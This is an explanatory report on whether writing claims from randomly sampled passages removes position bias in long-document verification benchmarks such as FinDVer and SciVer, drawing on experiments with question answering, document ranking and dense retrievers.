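# Does writing benchmark claims from randomly sampled passages remove position bias in long-document tests?

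## What does position bias mean in a test on long documents?

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a document supports or contradicts a claim. Researchers use it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on texts of a hundred pages or more. A benchmark for the task is a fixed collection of documents and claims. Human annotators label each claim beforehand as "entailed" if the document supports it or "refuted" if the document contradicts it. A model's accuracy is the share of claims it labels correctly.

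Annotators who choose their own passages to write claims from may favour some parts of a document over others. To counter bias from the position of evidence, *FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on company filings, and *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on scientific papers, had annotators write claims from randomly drawn parts of the document. But "position bias" can mean that claims come unevenly from across the document, that a system can use a shortcut to score well, or that a model has a weakness in how it reads. Random sampling does not affect all three in the same way.

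### A claim, a table and 40,000 words

Suppose a pump manufacturer files a 40,000-word annual report, and someone claims that capital spending in its marine division rose by 18 percent in 2025. A table in the notes to the accounts, about 31,000 words into the report, lists spending of $41.0 million for 2024 and $48.4 million for 2025. The increase is 7.4/41.0, or 18 percent, so the report entails the claim. If the claim had been 28 percent, the same table would refute it. The table is the evidence, meaning the paragraphs, tables or figures that settle whether a claim is true. The rest of the report is irrelevant to this claim, but nothing marks it as irrelevant in advance.

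A model can work only with text inside its context window, which Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines as everything the model can refer to while it writes an answer, including the answer itself. Developers measure the window in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. OpenAI's rule of thumb is 100 tokens to 75 English words, which puts the filing at about 53,000 tokens. Newer Claude models use smaller fragments. Anthropic equates a million of their tokens with roughly 555,000 words, which puts the filing at about 72,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, so the filing would take up about 7 percent of it on the higher estimate.

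The model may not use the table well even though the filing fits in its context window. Anthropic warns in the same documentation that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) likewise distinguishes the length of context available to a model from how effectively the model uses evidence.

Testers usually give a model a long document in one of two ways. In the long-context setting, the model receives all of it. Zhao and colleagues limited this setting to models with context windows above 100,000 tokens, enough for the longest filing in their collection. In the retrieval setting, a search step picks a few passages and the model receives only those. For FinDVer, the search step kept the ten paragraphs or tables most relevant to the claim and joined them in their original order.

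The retrieval setting adds another way to fail. If the search step misses the marine-division table, the model has nothing to verify the claim with, however well it reads. Such misses are common. Even with the best search method that Zhao and colleagues tried, ten passages recovered only about 52 percent of the evidence. Retrieval also changes what "position" refers to. A table three quarters of the way through the filing might be the fourth of ten passages the model sees, so a finding about position in one setting may not hold in the other.

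### Putting a number on position

Relative position is the location of the evidence as a fraction of the document's length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for search systems, calculates it by dividing the midpoint of the passage that answers a query by the length of the document, both in characters. Measured in words instead, the pump maker's table has a relative position of 31,000/40,000, or 0.775.

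The fraction allows comparison between documents of different lengths, but it leaves out the length itself. A relative position of 0.775 is word 1,550 in a short article and word 31,000 in the filing. A model that fails on the filing may be struggling with the amount of text rather than with how late the table appears. Zeng and colleagues therefore group queries by document length and compare positions only within a group.

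A single number also describes position poorly when a claim needs several pieces of evidence. Claims in SciVer need 2.6 on average. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, includes the average position of the evidence pages among the factors it examines, but an average can mislead because evidence at 0.1 and 0.9 has the same mean position as one table in the exact middle. Accuracy on DocScope tended to fall as the evidence pages got farther apart. *DocScope* concludes that the main difficulty is connecting distant pieces of evidence, more than finding evidence at a particular position. The simple fraction is enough for the marine-division claim, which needs only one table.

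### Evidence-location skew

Evidence-location skew is an uneven spread of evidence positions across a benchmark's items. Yu, Han and Park (2026) use the term for standard search benchmarks in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* The skew is a property of the dataset, so one can check for it without running a model, by calculating the relative position of the evidence for every item and plotting a histogram. Zeng and colleagues did this with twenty equal bins and found a broad spread in their own data. They contrast it with MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries in which the relevant text is concentrated near the start of documents.

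If annotators wrote 1,000 claims about filings like the pump maker's, each time reading from page one and stopping at the first fact that would make a decent claim, perhaps 800 of the claims would have their evidence in the first tenth of the filing. A claim based on the marine-division table would be one of the exceptions.

Some evidence suggests that people do work like this. In *Conversations with Documents* (2020), a study of questions that crowd workers asked about documents, always choosing the first passage as the relevant one had a precision of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for choosing at random and 0.32 for a standard keyword search. The study gives two possible reasons: the workers had seen the introduction before they wrote their questions, and those who marked the answers had read from beginning to end and may have stopped once they found one. Neither explanation was tested separately,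 but both would apply to an annotator working on a long filing.

### The shortcut

A system takes a shortcut when it scores well by favouring the place where evidence usually lies. The crudest example is an opening-only reader, which sees just the first part of a document and guesses when the evidence is not there. If such a reader sees the first tenth of each filing and never errs on what it can see, it gets 800 of the 1,000 claims above right from the text. It guesses between two labels for the other 200, which include the marine-division claim, and gets about 100 of them right. Its accuracy is therefore about 90 percent, although it has read only a tenth of each filing.

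*Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) reports that models which judged a document by its opening alone performed strongly on standard document-search collections, because the relevant passages tended to be near the start. A synthetic collection without that tendency was hard even for models built to accept long inputs. Someone who looked only at the standard collections could have concluded that reading the whole document brings little benefit.

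A model that favors the beginnings of documents can seem better at retrieval than it is when a test's evidence also lies mostly near the beginning. Yu and colleagues trained eight models as dense retrievers, which match queries to documents by comparing numerical representations of them. They trained one version of each model on evidence from the beginnings of documents and another on evidence spread evenly over beginning, middle and end. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose evidence lies mostly near the start, the early-trained versions averaged 0.491 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.357 for the evenly trained ones. On SciFact, whose evidence is less concentrated, the same early-trained versions scored lower than the evenly trained ones, 0.351 against 0.393.

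### The uneven position curve

A position curve shows how a model's accuracy varies with the location of the evidence. To draw one with the pump maker's filing, an experimenter would test the model with the marine-division table at the front, middle and end of the document, keep everything else the same, and repeat this with many other claims. If the model uses the evidence equally well everywhere, the curve is flat. Behera and colleagues measure two departures from a flat curve. Primacy is accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines position bias as performance that changes markedly with the position of the segment containing the answer.

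A model's position curve is not a fixed trait, because it depends on the task and the prompt. When Behera and colleagues switched to a different prompt template, one model's primacy fell from 7.0 percentage points to 0.5.

Even so, part of the pattern seems to come from the model rather than the text it reads. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) estimated how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to four models' predictions of the next word. Scrambling the words hardly changed the estimates, which had a correlation above 0.99 between ordinary and scrambled text. The models were small and older, and the inputs were very short, so the experiment helps explain where such preferences come from but provides little evidence about how a current model handles a 40,000-word filing.

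"Position bias" has another common use in multiple-choice tests, where a model may prefer option A or option B regardless of content. Li and colleagues found that the score of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, dropped by 56.9 points when they moved the correct answer from A to B. In long-document claim verification, the term instead concerns where the evidence lies in the document.

### Each can occur without the others

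A model that reads the whole filing might verify 85 percent of claims wherever the evidence lies. Its accuracy curve would be flat even on the same badly skewed collection, where 800 of the 1,000 claims have their evidence in the opening tenth, because the model takes no shortcut. It would still score 85 percent if the evidence were somewhere else.

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examines position bias in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short Wikipedia passages. In its training set, 28,263 of the 87,599 answers are in the first sentence of the passage. After training on the full set, BERT, an early language model, scored 88.68 out of 100 on questions with first-sentence answers and 88.61 on questions with later answers, so this degree of skew did no visible harm. Extreme skew can do harm. When Ko and colleagues trained the same model only on examples with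 first-sentence answers, it scored 85.81 and 12.12.

A model's accuracy can also vary by position when the evidence is spread evenly. If each tenth of the filings' length supplies exactly 100 claims, a model may still verify 90 percent of claims with evidence in the first or last third of a filing and only 70 percent of those with evidence in the middle third. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a dip of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*, even though they had set the evidence positions themselves.

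The shortcut is the hardest of the three to isolate, because the opening-only reader does depend on skew. On the evenly spread claims, it gets 100 right by reading and about 450 by guessing, an accuracy of 55 percent. But annual reports follow a standard order, which a system could use even without skew. Suppose the evidence for claims about lawsuits always lies near 0.2, for claims about revenue near 0.5, for claims about divisional spending near 0.775, and so on, so that the positions of all 1,000 claims together are evenly spread. A system that infers the section from the wording of the claim, and reads only that section, would score well. A histogram of the evidence positions would show no skew, and accuracy plotted against position would be flat, because every part of the filing is the usual place for some kind of claim. The shortcut would be detected only if someone moved the marine-division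 table to another section and the system missed it.

### Where random sampling acts

Drawing passages at random directly affects evidence-location skew. The annotator of the pump maker's filing now receives, say, two pages from the notes to the accounts and has to write a claim from them, instead of starting on page one. As long as the evidence stays within the passages drawn, the random draw, rather than the annotator's reading habits, determines its position in the document.

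Random sampling should therefore weaken the shortcut. In the example, the score of the opening-only reader falls from 90 percent to 55, close to what it would get by guessing. But the system that exploits the standard order of a filing would still have its advantage, because random sampling changes how often each section supplies a claim, not which section a given kind of claim comes from.

The way annotators choose passages does not affect how a model reads them, so the position curve stays the same. It does change how much each part of the curve counts toward the final score. The model that verifies 90 percent of claims at either end of a filing and 70 percent in the middle third would score 88 percent if 80 percent of the evidence were in the first third and 10 percent in each of the others. With the evidence evenly spread, it would score 83 percent. The lower score gives the middle of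 the document its proper weight, but it is still an average, and someone who saw only that average could not tell this model from one that verifies 83 percent of claims everywhere.

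## How do FinDVer and SciVer pick the passages that claims are written from?

FinDVer and SciVer randomly sample different things, and SciVer also has an explicit rule for how much a claim must depend on what was sampled.

### FinDVer's procedure

For FinDVer, Zhao and colleagues collected 523 company filings from early 2024. For each claim, they drew several passages at random from one filing, which they call "document contexts", and an expert annotator wrote a claim that these passages entail. The claims fall into three subsets: information extraction, numerical reasoning, and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which requires some background in finance.

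The annotator then searched the entire filing for evidence and recorded the index of every relevant paragraph and table, so the recorded evidence can lie well outside the sampled passages. Suppose the sample from the pump maker's filing includes the marine-division table, and the annotator writes that spending rose by 18 percent. If a paragraph near the front of the filing repeats the two spending figures, the annotator should list it as evidence alongside the table, even though that paragraph was not sampled.

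To make a refuted claim, an annotator writes an entailed one in the same way and then changes it until the evidence contradicts it. One example in the preprint by Zhao and colleagues is about net interest expense, which is normally a company's interest costs minus the interest it earns. The calculation is 183,479 − 2,483 = 180,996, which doesn't match the claim, so the claim is labeled "refuted". To get this right, a model has to find both numbers, know to subtract one from the other, and compare the result with the claim.

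Altering a claim does not move its evidence, so refuted claims should have about the same spread of evidence positions as entailed ones, and a model should not be able to guess the label from the position. However, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SciClaimEval*, a later benchmark of claims from scientific papers, that the wording of edited claims can contain telltale signs, such as an added "not". A model that learned to spot these signs could do better than chance without finding the evidence. To avoid this, *SciClaimEval* keeps sentences as they appeared in published papers and alters the tables and figures instead, for example by changing a cell or swapping the labels in a chart's legend.

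Once a FinDVer claim is finished, a second annotator writes out the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the label, and a third validates the example. This quality check can catch a wrong label or a missing table, but it is not designed to spread the evidence evenly through the document.

### How many claims FinDVer has

FinDVer has 2,100 claims according to the conference proceedings paper and 2,400 according to the preprint. The abstract in the ACL Anthology, the online archive where the proceedings appear, gives 4,000 claims in four subsets. The Anthology abstract also mentions 25 models, whereas the conclusion of the proceedings paper mentions 19. The abstract probably describes a different stage of the project.

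The scores in the proceedings fit the figure of 2,100 claims. Zhao and colleagues divided the claims into two sets, testmini and test. On testmini, every model's score on every subset is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which fits 200 claims per subset. On test, every such score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which fits 500 claims per subset. That would make 600 claims in testmini and 1,500 in test, for a total of 2,100.

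The two versions of the paper also give different figures for the amount of evidence per claim, so anyone citing a FinDVer statistic should say which version it comes from.

### SciVer's procedure

FinDVer and SciVer share three authors and use similar procedures. For SciVer, Wang and colleagues used 1,113 computer-science papers from September to November 2024 and recruited 18 annotators, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications in the relevant subfield.

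Before any passages were drawn, the annotators cut sections not needed to understand the main research problem, such as related work, acknowledgments, references and appendices. Wang and colleagues explain that full papers are too long for some models and may overwhelm them.

The cuts change the relative position of whatever remains. In a 12,000-word paper whose last 4,000 words are references and appendices, a table at word 6,000 has a relative position of 0.5 in the published version and 0.75 after the cuts. A table in an appendix cannot become evidence. SciVer's sampling can therefore spread claims only over the shortened paper, not the full published version.

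The annotation software then picked three charts or tables at random, together with the paragraphs around them. The annotator wrote an entailed claim for which a reader would need at least one of the three. The claim also had to fit a type of reasoning set in advance:

- direct claims rest on a single piece of information
- parallel claims combine several sources
- sequential claims need a chain of steps
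- analytical claims need expert knowledge as well

One claim in SciVer is that the method HiGen-FT is more accurate than HiGen-Va on all types of questions in the TriviaQA dataset. A single bar chart refutes this, because it shows HiGen-FT ahead in four categories but behind in the one labelled "Other". Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model that can read images, misread that bar and accepted the claim. Another claim, about a system called HtmlRAG, needs both a results table and the 49th paragraph of the paper, which describes the method. If the table was selected at random, the annotator could still have found the paragraph anywhere in the shortened paper.

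The rule therefore requires only one piece of evidence to come from the randomly sampled passage. SciVer's claims need 2.6 pieces on average, so annotators could in principle have chosen where more than half of the evidence comes from.

As in FinDVer, refuted claims in SciVer are altered versions of entailed ones. A second expert marked the evidence and the label again, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on the label 94.0 percent of the time. In a final round, another expert checked, among other things, that nobody could verify the claim from the text alone, and these checks led to revisions of 232 claims. SciVer has 3,000 claims, half entailed and half refuted, with 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

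SciVer samples passages at random to "reduce bias stemming from the positioning of evidence". FinDVer gives much the same reason. Neither paper states whether the bias is in the dataset or in the models.

It is also hard to tell how long SciVer's documents are. SciVer reports an average context of under 600 words, with about one chart and half a table. The full papers must be longer, since several examples cite evidence from around the 50th paragraph. If models received only these 600 words, the pump maker's filing would be about 70 times as long, and SciVer would reveal little about reading long documents. But SciVer also describes models as going through the full context of a paper. In one experiment, even the best method of searching for the five most relevant pieces missed 19 percent of the evidence, which suggests that there was much more to search than one chart and a few paragraphs.

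### What the papers leave out

Zhao and colleagues do not report how they drew the passages. They could have drawn paragraphs, pages or stretches of a fixed number of tokens, and each choice gives a different spread. Suppose the notes to the pump maker's accounts contain 30 percent of the filing's words but 50 percent of its paragraphs and tables, because the notes consist of many short items. Sampling by tokens would select from the notes about 30 percent of the time, while giving every paragraph and table the same chance would select from them 50 percent of the time. Both methods are random, but only the first spreads passages evenly over the length of the filing.

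SciVer is clearer on this point, because it draws charts and tables, three at a time. The claims will therefore tend to come from the parts of a paper where charts and tables appear. If most of them are in the results section, most of the draws will come from there too.

Neither paper includes a histogram of evidence positions, which would show directly whether the random draw had spread the evidence evenly through the documents. Making one would require no new annotation, because both benchmarks record which paragraphs and tables serve as evidence. However, SciVer numbers paragraphs, figures and tables separately, so one would need each paper's layout to know whether Table 1 comes before or after paragraph 49. One would also have to choose between measuring position in the published paper and in the shortened version.

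Wang and colleagues also do not report accuracy by position. They do plot accuracy against the number of pieces of evidence that a claim needs, and accuracy falls as that number rises. Position could account for some of the drop, since claims that need more evidence probably have it spread more widely, but the plot cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the amount of evidence.

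Two other SciVer results are relevant to position bias but do not measure it. In a sample of 100 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most common kind, at 32 percent, was a failure to find or consider all the key evidence. Some of these failures may be due to where the evidence was, but SciVer does not break them down by location. SciVer also tested models on the annotated evidence alone. Accuracy on the validation set rose from 63.8 to 73.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2 to 75.3 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The irrelevant material clearly lowered accuracy, but removing it also brings the evidence together and shortens the input, so the gain cannot be attributed to position.

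### Most of FinDVer's claims were tested only with retrieval

Zhao and colleagues tested models in the long-context setting only on testmini. On the larger test set, they used only the retrieval setting because they had limited computing power. If the sizes above are right, they never gave models the full filing for 1,500 of the 2,100 claims (71 percent).

If the ten retrieved passages average 150 words each, a model checking a claim about the pump maker is given 1,500 words instead of 40,000. The filing's length still has some effect because the search step has more text to search in a longer filing, but the model no longer has to find one table among hundreds of paragraphs. The passages used to write the claims were drawn at random from the full filing, but most of the scores come from a setting in which the model gets only the retrieved passages.

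Even in the long-context setting, the evidence is thin. Only six of the 19 models took part, since the others could not accept documents of that length. And 600 claims are not many for a breakdown by position. If each tenth of the filings' length supplied 60 claims, and a model had an accuracy of 75.7 percent, as GPT-4o did, the margin of error for each tenth at 95 percent confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.757 × 0.243 / 60) ≈ 0.11,

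or 11 percentage points in either direction. Dividing the filings into thirds, with 200 claims each, would bring the margin down to about 6 points. A histogram of evidence positions would have been informative at this size, but a position curve could have revealed only a large effect.

### Scores in 2024 and since

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model in the proceedings version of FinDVer, scoring 77.2 percent on testmini in the long-context setting and 75.0 percent with retrieval. GPT-4o scored 75.7 and 73.7 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent. Financial experts scored 93.3 percent and computer-science students 86.7 percent, both on a sample of only 60 claims.

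The stronger models did slightly better with the whole filing, and weaker ones such as Qwen2-72B did slightly better with ten passages. The differences were about two points or less, and the reported scores are not entirely reliable. A second table in the same paper, on the effect of step-by-step reasoning, lists GPT-4o at 77.2 and 75.0 percent, which are Claude's scores in the main table. In the preprint by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 82.4 percent with the whole filing and 75.3 percent with retrieval. GPT-4o's advantage from reading the whole filing is therefore 2 points in the paper and 7 in the preprint, which used a different-sized version of the benchmark, so neither figure supports a strong conclusion.

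OpenAI's o4-mini had the best SciVer result of 2025, scoring 77.7 percent on the test set. GPT-4o scored 73.9 percent, and two human experts averaged 93.8 percent on a sample of 40 claims.

Not all newer models score higher than that. In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) report 62.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 70.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also trained small open models to use tools that enlarge part of a figure or pick out a row of a table, which raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 70.1 to 81.2 percent. The highest score in their comparison, 84.4 percent, came from the larger Qwen3.5-9B, trained with an existing method, OpenThinkIMG.

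The SciVer scores that Zhou and colleagues list don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse at this task than GPT-4o, because the two models were probably tested on different sets of claims. Zhou and colleagues list 2,000 claims for training and another 2,000 for testing, but the benchmark has only 3,000. GPT-5.4's results on the four types of reasoning match 137 correct out of 256, 186 out of 248, 163 out of 245 and 143 out of 251, or 629 out of 1,000 in total. Together with the training claims, these make exactly 750 claims of each type. So they seem to have trained on 2,000 claims and tested on the remaining 1,000. That is a sound procedure, but the results are not directly comparable with the 2025 scores, which come from a test set of 2,000. The 73.9 percent they list for GPT-4o matches the older result and was probably copied from it.

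The training gains are more informative because they compare the same model on the same claims. They suggest that much of SciVer's difficulty lies in reading charts and tables correctly. A model that misreads a bar will get the claim wrong wherever the chart appears, so a low score on SciVer is weak evidence of position bias.

Later work with FinDVer provides even less evidence about long documents. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reuses its claims to study how models judge financial misinformation, but the prompt includes the related evidence from the report, so the model does not have to look for it. *VeriFin* (2026) proposes a method for checking financial claims and uses "FinDVer" as the name of a rival method tested on other datasets, so the scores under that name are not results on the benchmark.

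## Do models exploit evidence that sits in a predictable place?

Sampling passages at random is useful only if models would otherwise exploit evidence that tends to appear in one place. Experiments on question answering and document search show that models do this after training on examples with that pattern. Much less is known about models without such training, which are the ones FinDVer was built to test.

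### Training on first sentences only

The clearest early demonstration comes from Ko and colleagues, who trained BERT and two other models only on SQuAD questions with first-sentence answers, then tested them on questions with answers anywhere in the passage. They also trained each model on a random sample of SQuAD of the same size, so the two training sets differed in the position of the answers but not in their number.

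BERT scored 85.06 out of 100 when trained on the random sample and 37.48 when trained on examples with answers in the first sentence. XLNet, a model that represents word positions relative to one another, fell from 88.32 to 45.27, and BiDAF, an older model, fell from 70.52 to 27.92. Nearly all of the drop in BERT's score came from questions whose answers came after the first sentence.

These models answer a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage, so they can easily learn to favor positions near the top. To check that position was the cause, Ko and colleagues changed the same first-sentence examples in two ways. BERT's score recovered to 81.18 when they deleted everything after the first sentence of each training passage, and to 81.90 when they kept the whole passage but shuffled its sentences. After either change, the answers no longer clustered at one end of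 the model's input. Neither change is a good general fix, because a model trained on single or shuffled sentences gets little training in combining information from several sentences in order.

Other remedies did not change the text. Randomly altering the position numbers that BERT receives with each word raised its score to only 50.49. Pushing the model to preserve the same amount of information about every word, regardless of position, brought the score to only 39.96.

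In the most successful remedy, Ko and colleagues trained BERT by combining its output with that of a crude predictor that ignores the question and always favors the first sentence. Because the predictor already accounted for the position of the answers, BERT had to learn which words answer the question. At test time they removed the predictor and used BERT alone.

BERT's score depended heavily on how much weight the crude predictor received. In the simplest version, the predictor multiplied the relative probability of every word in the first sentence by e, or about 2.7, and BERT scored only 42.24. In a second version, the model learned a weight for each example. The weight averaged 7.42, a factor of e^7.42, or about 1,700. With the predictor accounting for that much of the pattern, BERT scored 81.64 overall and 79.79 on questions with later answers. On the full training set, the same method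 lowered the score only slightly, from 88.63 to 88.44.

The method was less effective on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. BERT scored 27.99 after training on first-sentence answers, and the method raised this to 44.50. BERT scored 69.94 after training on all of NewsQA, although it also had more training examples.

The damage also depends on how tightly the answers cluster. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on SQuAD answers from the fifth sentence or later, it scored 66.69, even though that training set was less than half the size of the first-sentence set. Those answers are spread over a range of positions, so position gives the model a weaker cue.

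These findings come from tasks quite different from claim verification. A model that checks the pump maker's capital spending has to output "entailed" or "refuted", not point to a place in the filing. Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to show less position bias, but they did not test any.

### When the first 512 tokens are enough

Document ranking, which orders documents by their relevance to a search query, is closer in this respect because the system judges a whole document instead of pointing to a place in it. *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 20 long-document rankers with versions of the same models that read only the first 512 tokens, or about 380 words.

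On standard collections, reading past a document's opening improved rankers' results by at most about 5 percent on average. The ranker that improved most took 2.5 times as long to run as its opening-only counterpart. Big-Bird, a model designed for long inputs, did 7.3 percent worse on average when it read more.

Boytsov and colleagues estimated that 86 percent of the relevant passages in MS MARCO begin within the first 477 tokens of the document. The figure was 84 percent in a related dataset where people had marked the relevant text by hand.

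They built a synthetic collection without this tendency, MS MARCO FarRelevant. Each document is a string of unrelated passages totaling up to 1,431 tokens. Exactly one passage is relevant to the query, and it never starts within the first 512 tokens.

The score for this test is the mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores 1 if the relevant document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and these scores are averaged. Putting the candidate documents in random order gives 0.052. The opening-only rankers scored between 0.015 and 0.021 after their usual training on MS MARCO. Extra training on 50,000 FarRelevant queries raised their scores only to about 0.09, as expected for models whose input excludes the relevant passage.

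More surprisingly, several rankers that could process the later evidence also did badly at first. MosaicBERT, which accepts long inputs, scored 0.120 after training on MS MARCO and 0.397 after extra training on FarRelevant. Another ranker, Neural Model 1, rose from 0.085 to 0.396. They could evidently use evidence from later in a document, but they had not learned to do so from MS MARCO.

Results from a simpler ranker called MaxP suggest that disjointed text was not the main obstacle in FarRelevant, whose documents are pieced together from separate passages, though getting used to such text might explain some of the improvement. MaxP scored 0.297 on these documents with no extra training and 0.328 with it. It scores each chunk of a document separately and keeps the highest score, so it has less opportunity to learn that relevant text comes first.

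The final version of the study, published in December 2025 as *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, adds RankGPT, a method that prompts general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rank documents. On FarRelevant, it also performed about as well as random ordering. Boytsov and colleagues attribute such results to rankers overfitting to the usual position of relevant text. The evidence supports this explanation well for the models they trained themselves, since the extra training fixed the problem, but it is harder to establish for commercial models whose training data is not public.

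### Changing where the training evidence lies

MS MARCO has other peculiarities besides its skew, so a ranker trained on it might favor openings for a different reason. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues tested directly whether the skew was the cause by training copies of the same models on data with the evidence in different positions.

Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters into three equal parts. For each part, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a search query meant to be answerable from that part only. Three other models then scored how well each part matched the query, and the researchers kept a query only if all three scored the intended part at least 0.3 higher than either of the others. Of 2.95 million queries, 481,236 passed. In a separate check, a language model judged that 90.4 percent of the queries that met this standard could be answered only from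 the intended part.

They assembled four training sets from these queries, each with about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths. The evidence was always in the beginning of the document in one set, the middle in another and the end in a third. In the fourth, it was spread evenly over the three parts. They trained eight models on each set. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion, and differed in how they represent word order. The TinyLlama version has no explicit representation of it.

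Every model became biased toward the position it was trained on. One test sorts SQuAD questions by how far into the passage the answer appears. When the answer was within the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. When the answer came after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends.

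Yu and colleagues summarize such differences with a position sensitivity index:

index = 1 − (lowest score at any position) / (highest score at any position)

An index of 0 means position makes no difference. After training on evidence at the beginning, ModernBERT-large scored 0.778 on a test with longer texts when the evidence was at the beginning and 0.447 when it was at the end, which gives an index of 1 − 0.447/0.778, or about 0.43. After training on evenly spread evidence, its index was 0.12. Across models and tests, training on evenly spread evidence lowered the index by 56 to 87 percent compared with the worst version trained on a single position. This training did not noticeably hurt average performance. On the SQuAD test, it produced the best average for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

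The beginning of an article usually contains different material from the end, so a model that appears to prefer beginnings might instead prefer definitions and summaries. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues took 15,000 queries and moved the same evidence to the beginning, middle or end of its document, keeping the surrounding text the same. This changed the score by as much as 37.7 points on a 100-point scale for ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings, but by less than one point for the evenly trained version.

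The training could also reverse a model's existing tendency. Before Qwen3-0.6B learned to retrieve, its representations of documents depended mostly on the final third. After training on beginnings, they depended mostly on the first third. Although its retrieval training used only English queries, the model favored the same positions in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

A retriever's position bias can also affect the final answer. Yu and colleagues gave each version's top passage to a second model, which used it to answer a question. With the retriever trained on beginnings, the second model scored 52.3 out of 100 when the answer was in the first 100 characters of its passage and 28.9 when it came after the first 500. With the evenly trained retriever, the scores were 47.5 and 45.4.

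### When the skew in the test matches the skew in training

On FEVER, with its early evidence, the retrievers trained on beginnings beat the evenly trained ones, but on SciFact they did not. Yu and colleagues also tested the versions trained on middles and ends, and added HotpotQA, a third collection whose evidence lies mostly near the start. The average scores of the eight models were as follows:

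| Position of evidence in training | FEVER | HotpotQA | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.491 | 0.338 | 0.351 |
| Middle | 0.164 | 0.192 | 0.368 |
| End | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.340 |
| Evenly spread | 0.357 | 0.284 | 0.393 |

On FEVER, the versions trained on beginnings scored more than three times as high as those trained on ends, but on SciFact the two scored almost the same.

The pattern is consistent across individual models. On FEVER and HotpotQA, all eight did better after training on beginnings than after training evenly across positions. On SciFact, six did better after even training, while BERT and Longformer did better after training on beginnings (Longformer by only 0.001).

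SciFact also differs from the other two collections in subject matter. It consists of scientific abstracts, whereas FEVER and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, as do the training documents. The comparison between collections therefore isolates the effect of skew less cleanly than the experiment with moved evidence. But subject matter alone would not explain why training on ends was so much worse than training on beginnings for FEVER and HotpotQA but not for SciFact, since both kinds of training used Wikipedia documents.

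Correcting the training data worked better for Yu and colleagues than in *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, which reports only limited success. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) had better results with a related problem, in which a language model orders a list of 20 passages and neglects the ones near the end. Its remedy varied the positions of the relevant passages in the training examples and adjusted how much each position counted in training. This mostly helped relevant passages near the end of the list, but the study did not test longer lists.

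### Language models that write the questions

If a language model had written FinDVer's claims from whole filings, the evidence would probably have been unevenly spread too. Chan and Chan (2026) came across this problem in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* while designing a login system that asks users about their own documents. If most of the questions came from the opening of a document, an attacker would need to know less of it to answer them.

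In one test, ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote 20 security questions about each of three documents, which were then divided into four parts with equal numbers of words. Both models drew disproportionately on the beginning and the end. But each model wrote only 60 questions. If the questions were independent and equally likely to come from any quarter, a given quarter would supply 15 on average, and anything from 9 to 21 would be unremarkable. Three documents are also too few to show much about how the pattern varies with the kind of text. The result is suggestive, but it is not a sound basis for predicting the size of the skew in a 40,000-word filing.

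Chan and Chan split the document into sections and had the model write the same number of questions about each, so that the model no longer determined which sections the questions covered. FinDVer takes a similar approach with human annotators.

Even when each query is assigned to a part of the document, filtering can leave the queries unevenly spread. For the much larger set from Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote 2.95 million queries for the beginning, middle and end of each article, so about a third should have been aimed at each part. Of the queries that survived the filter, 70 percent were aimed at the beginning, 13 percent at the middle and 17 percent at the end. This implies that about 34 percent of the queries about beginnings survived, compared with 6 percent of those about middles and 8 percent of those about ends.

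The filtering models scored each part separately, so they could not have favored the first part merely because it came first. More likely, they favored it because the opening of a Wikipedia article names the subject and summarizes what follows, so it often matches queries about later parts too. The opening of an annual report may do something similar. Filtering claims for quality after drawing passages at random can bring back some of the skew that the random draw removed.

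In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) had a language model write questions from one sentence of a Wikipedia summary at a time, then removed faulty questions. The positions of the answers were still skewed towards the start. This may be partly because they measured position by counting sentences from the beginning. Some summaries are too short to have a sixth sentence, for example, so counting this way can produce skew even if the questions are spread evenly over the length of each document.

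### What carries over to FinDVer

The strongest effects in these experiments appeared after researchers had trained a model on skewed examples. FinDVer has two test sets and no training set, so a model tested without fine-tuning cannot learn where FinDVer's evidence usually lies and can use only patterns learned in earlier training.

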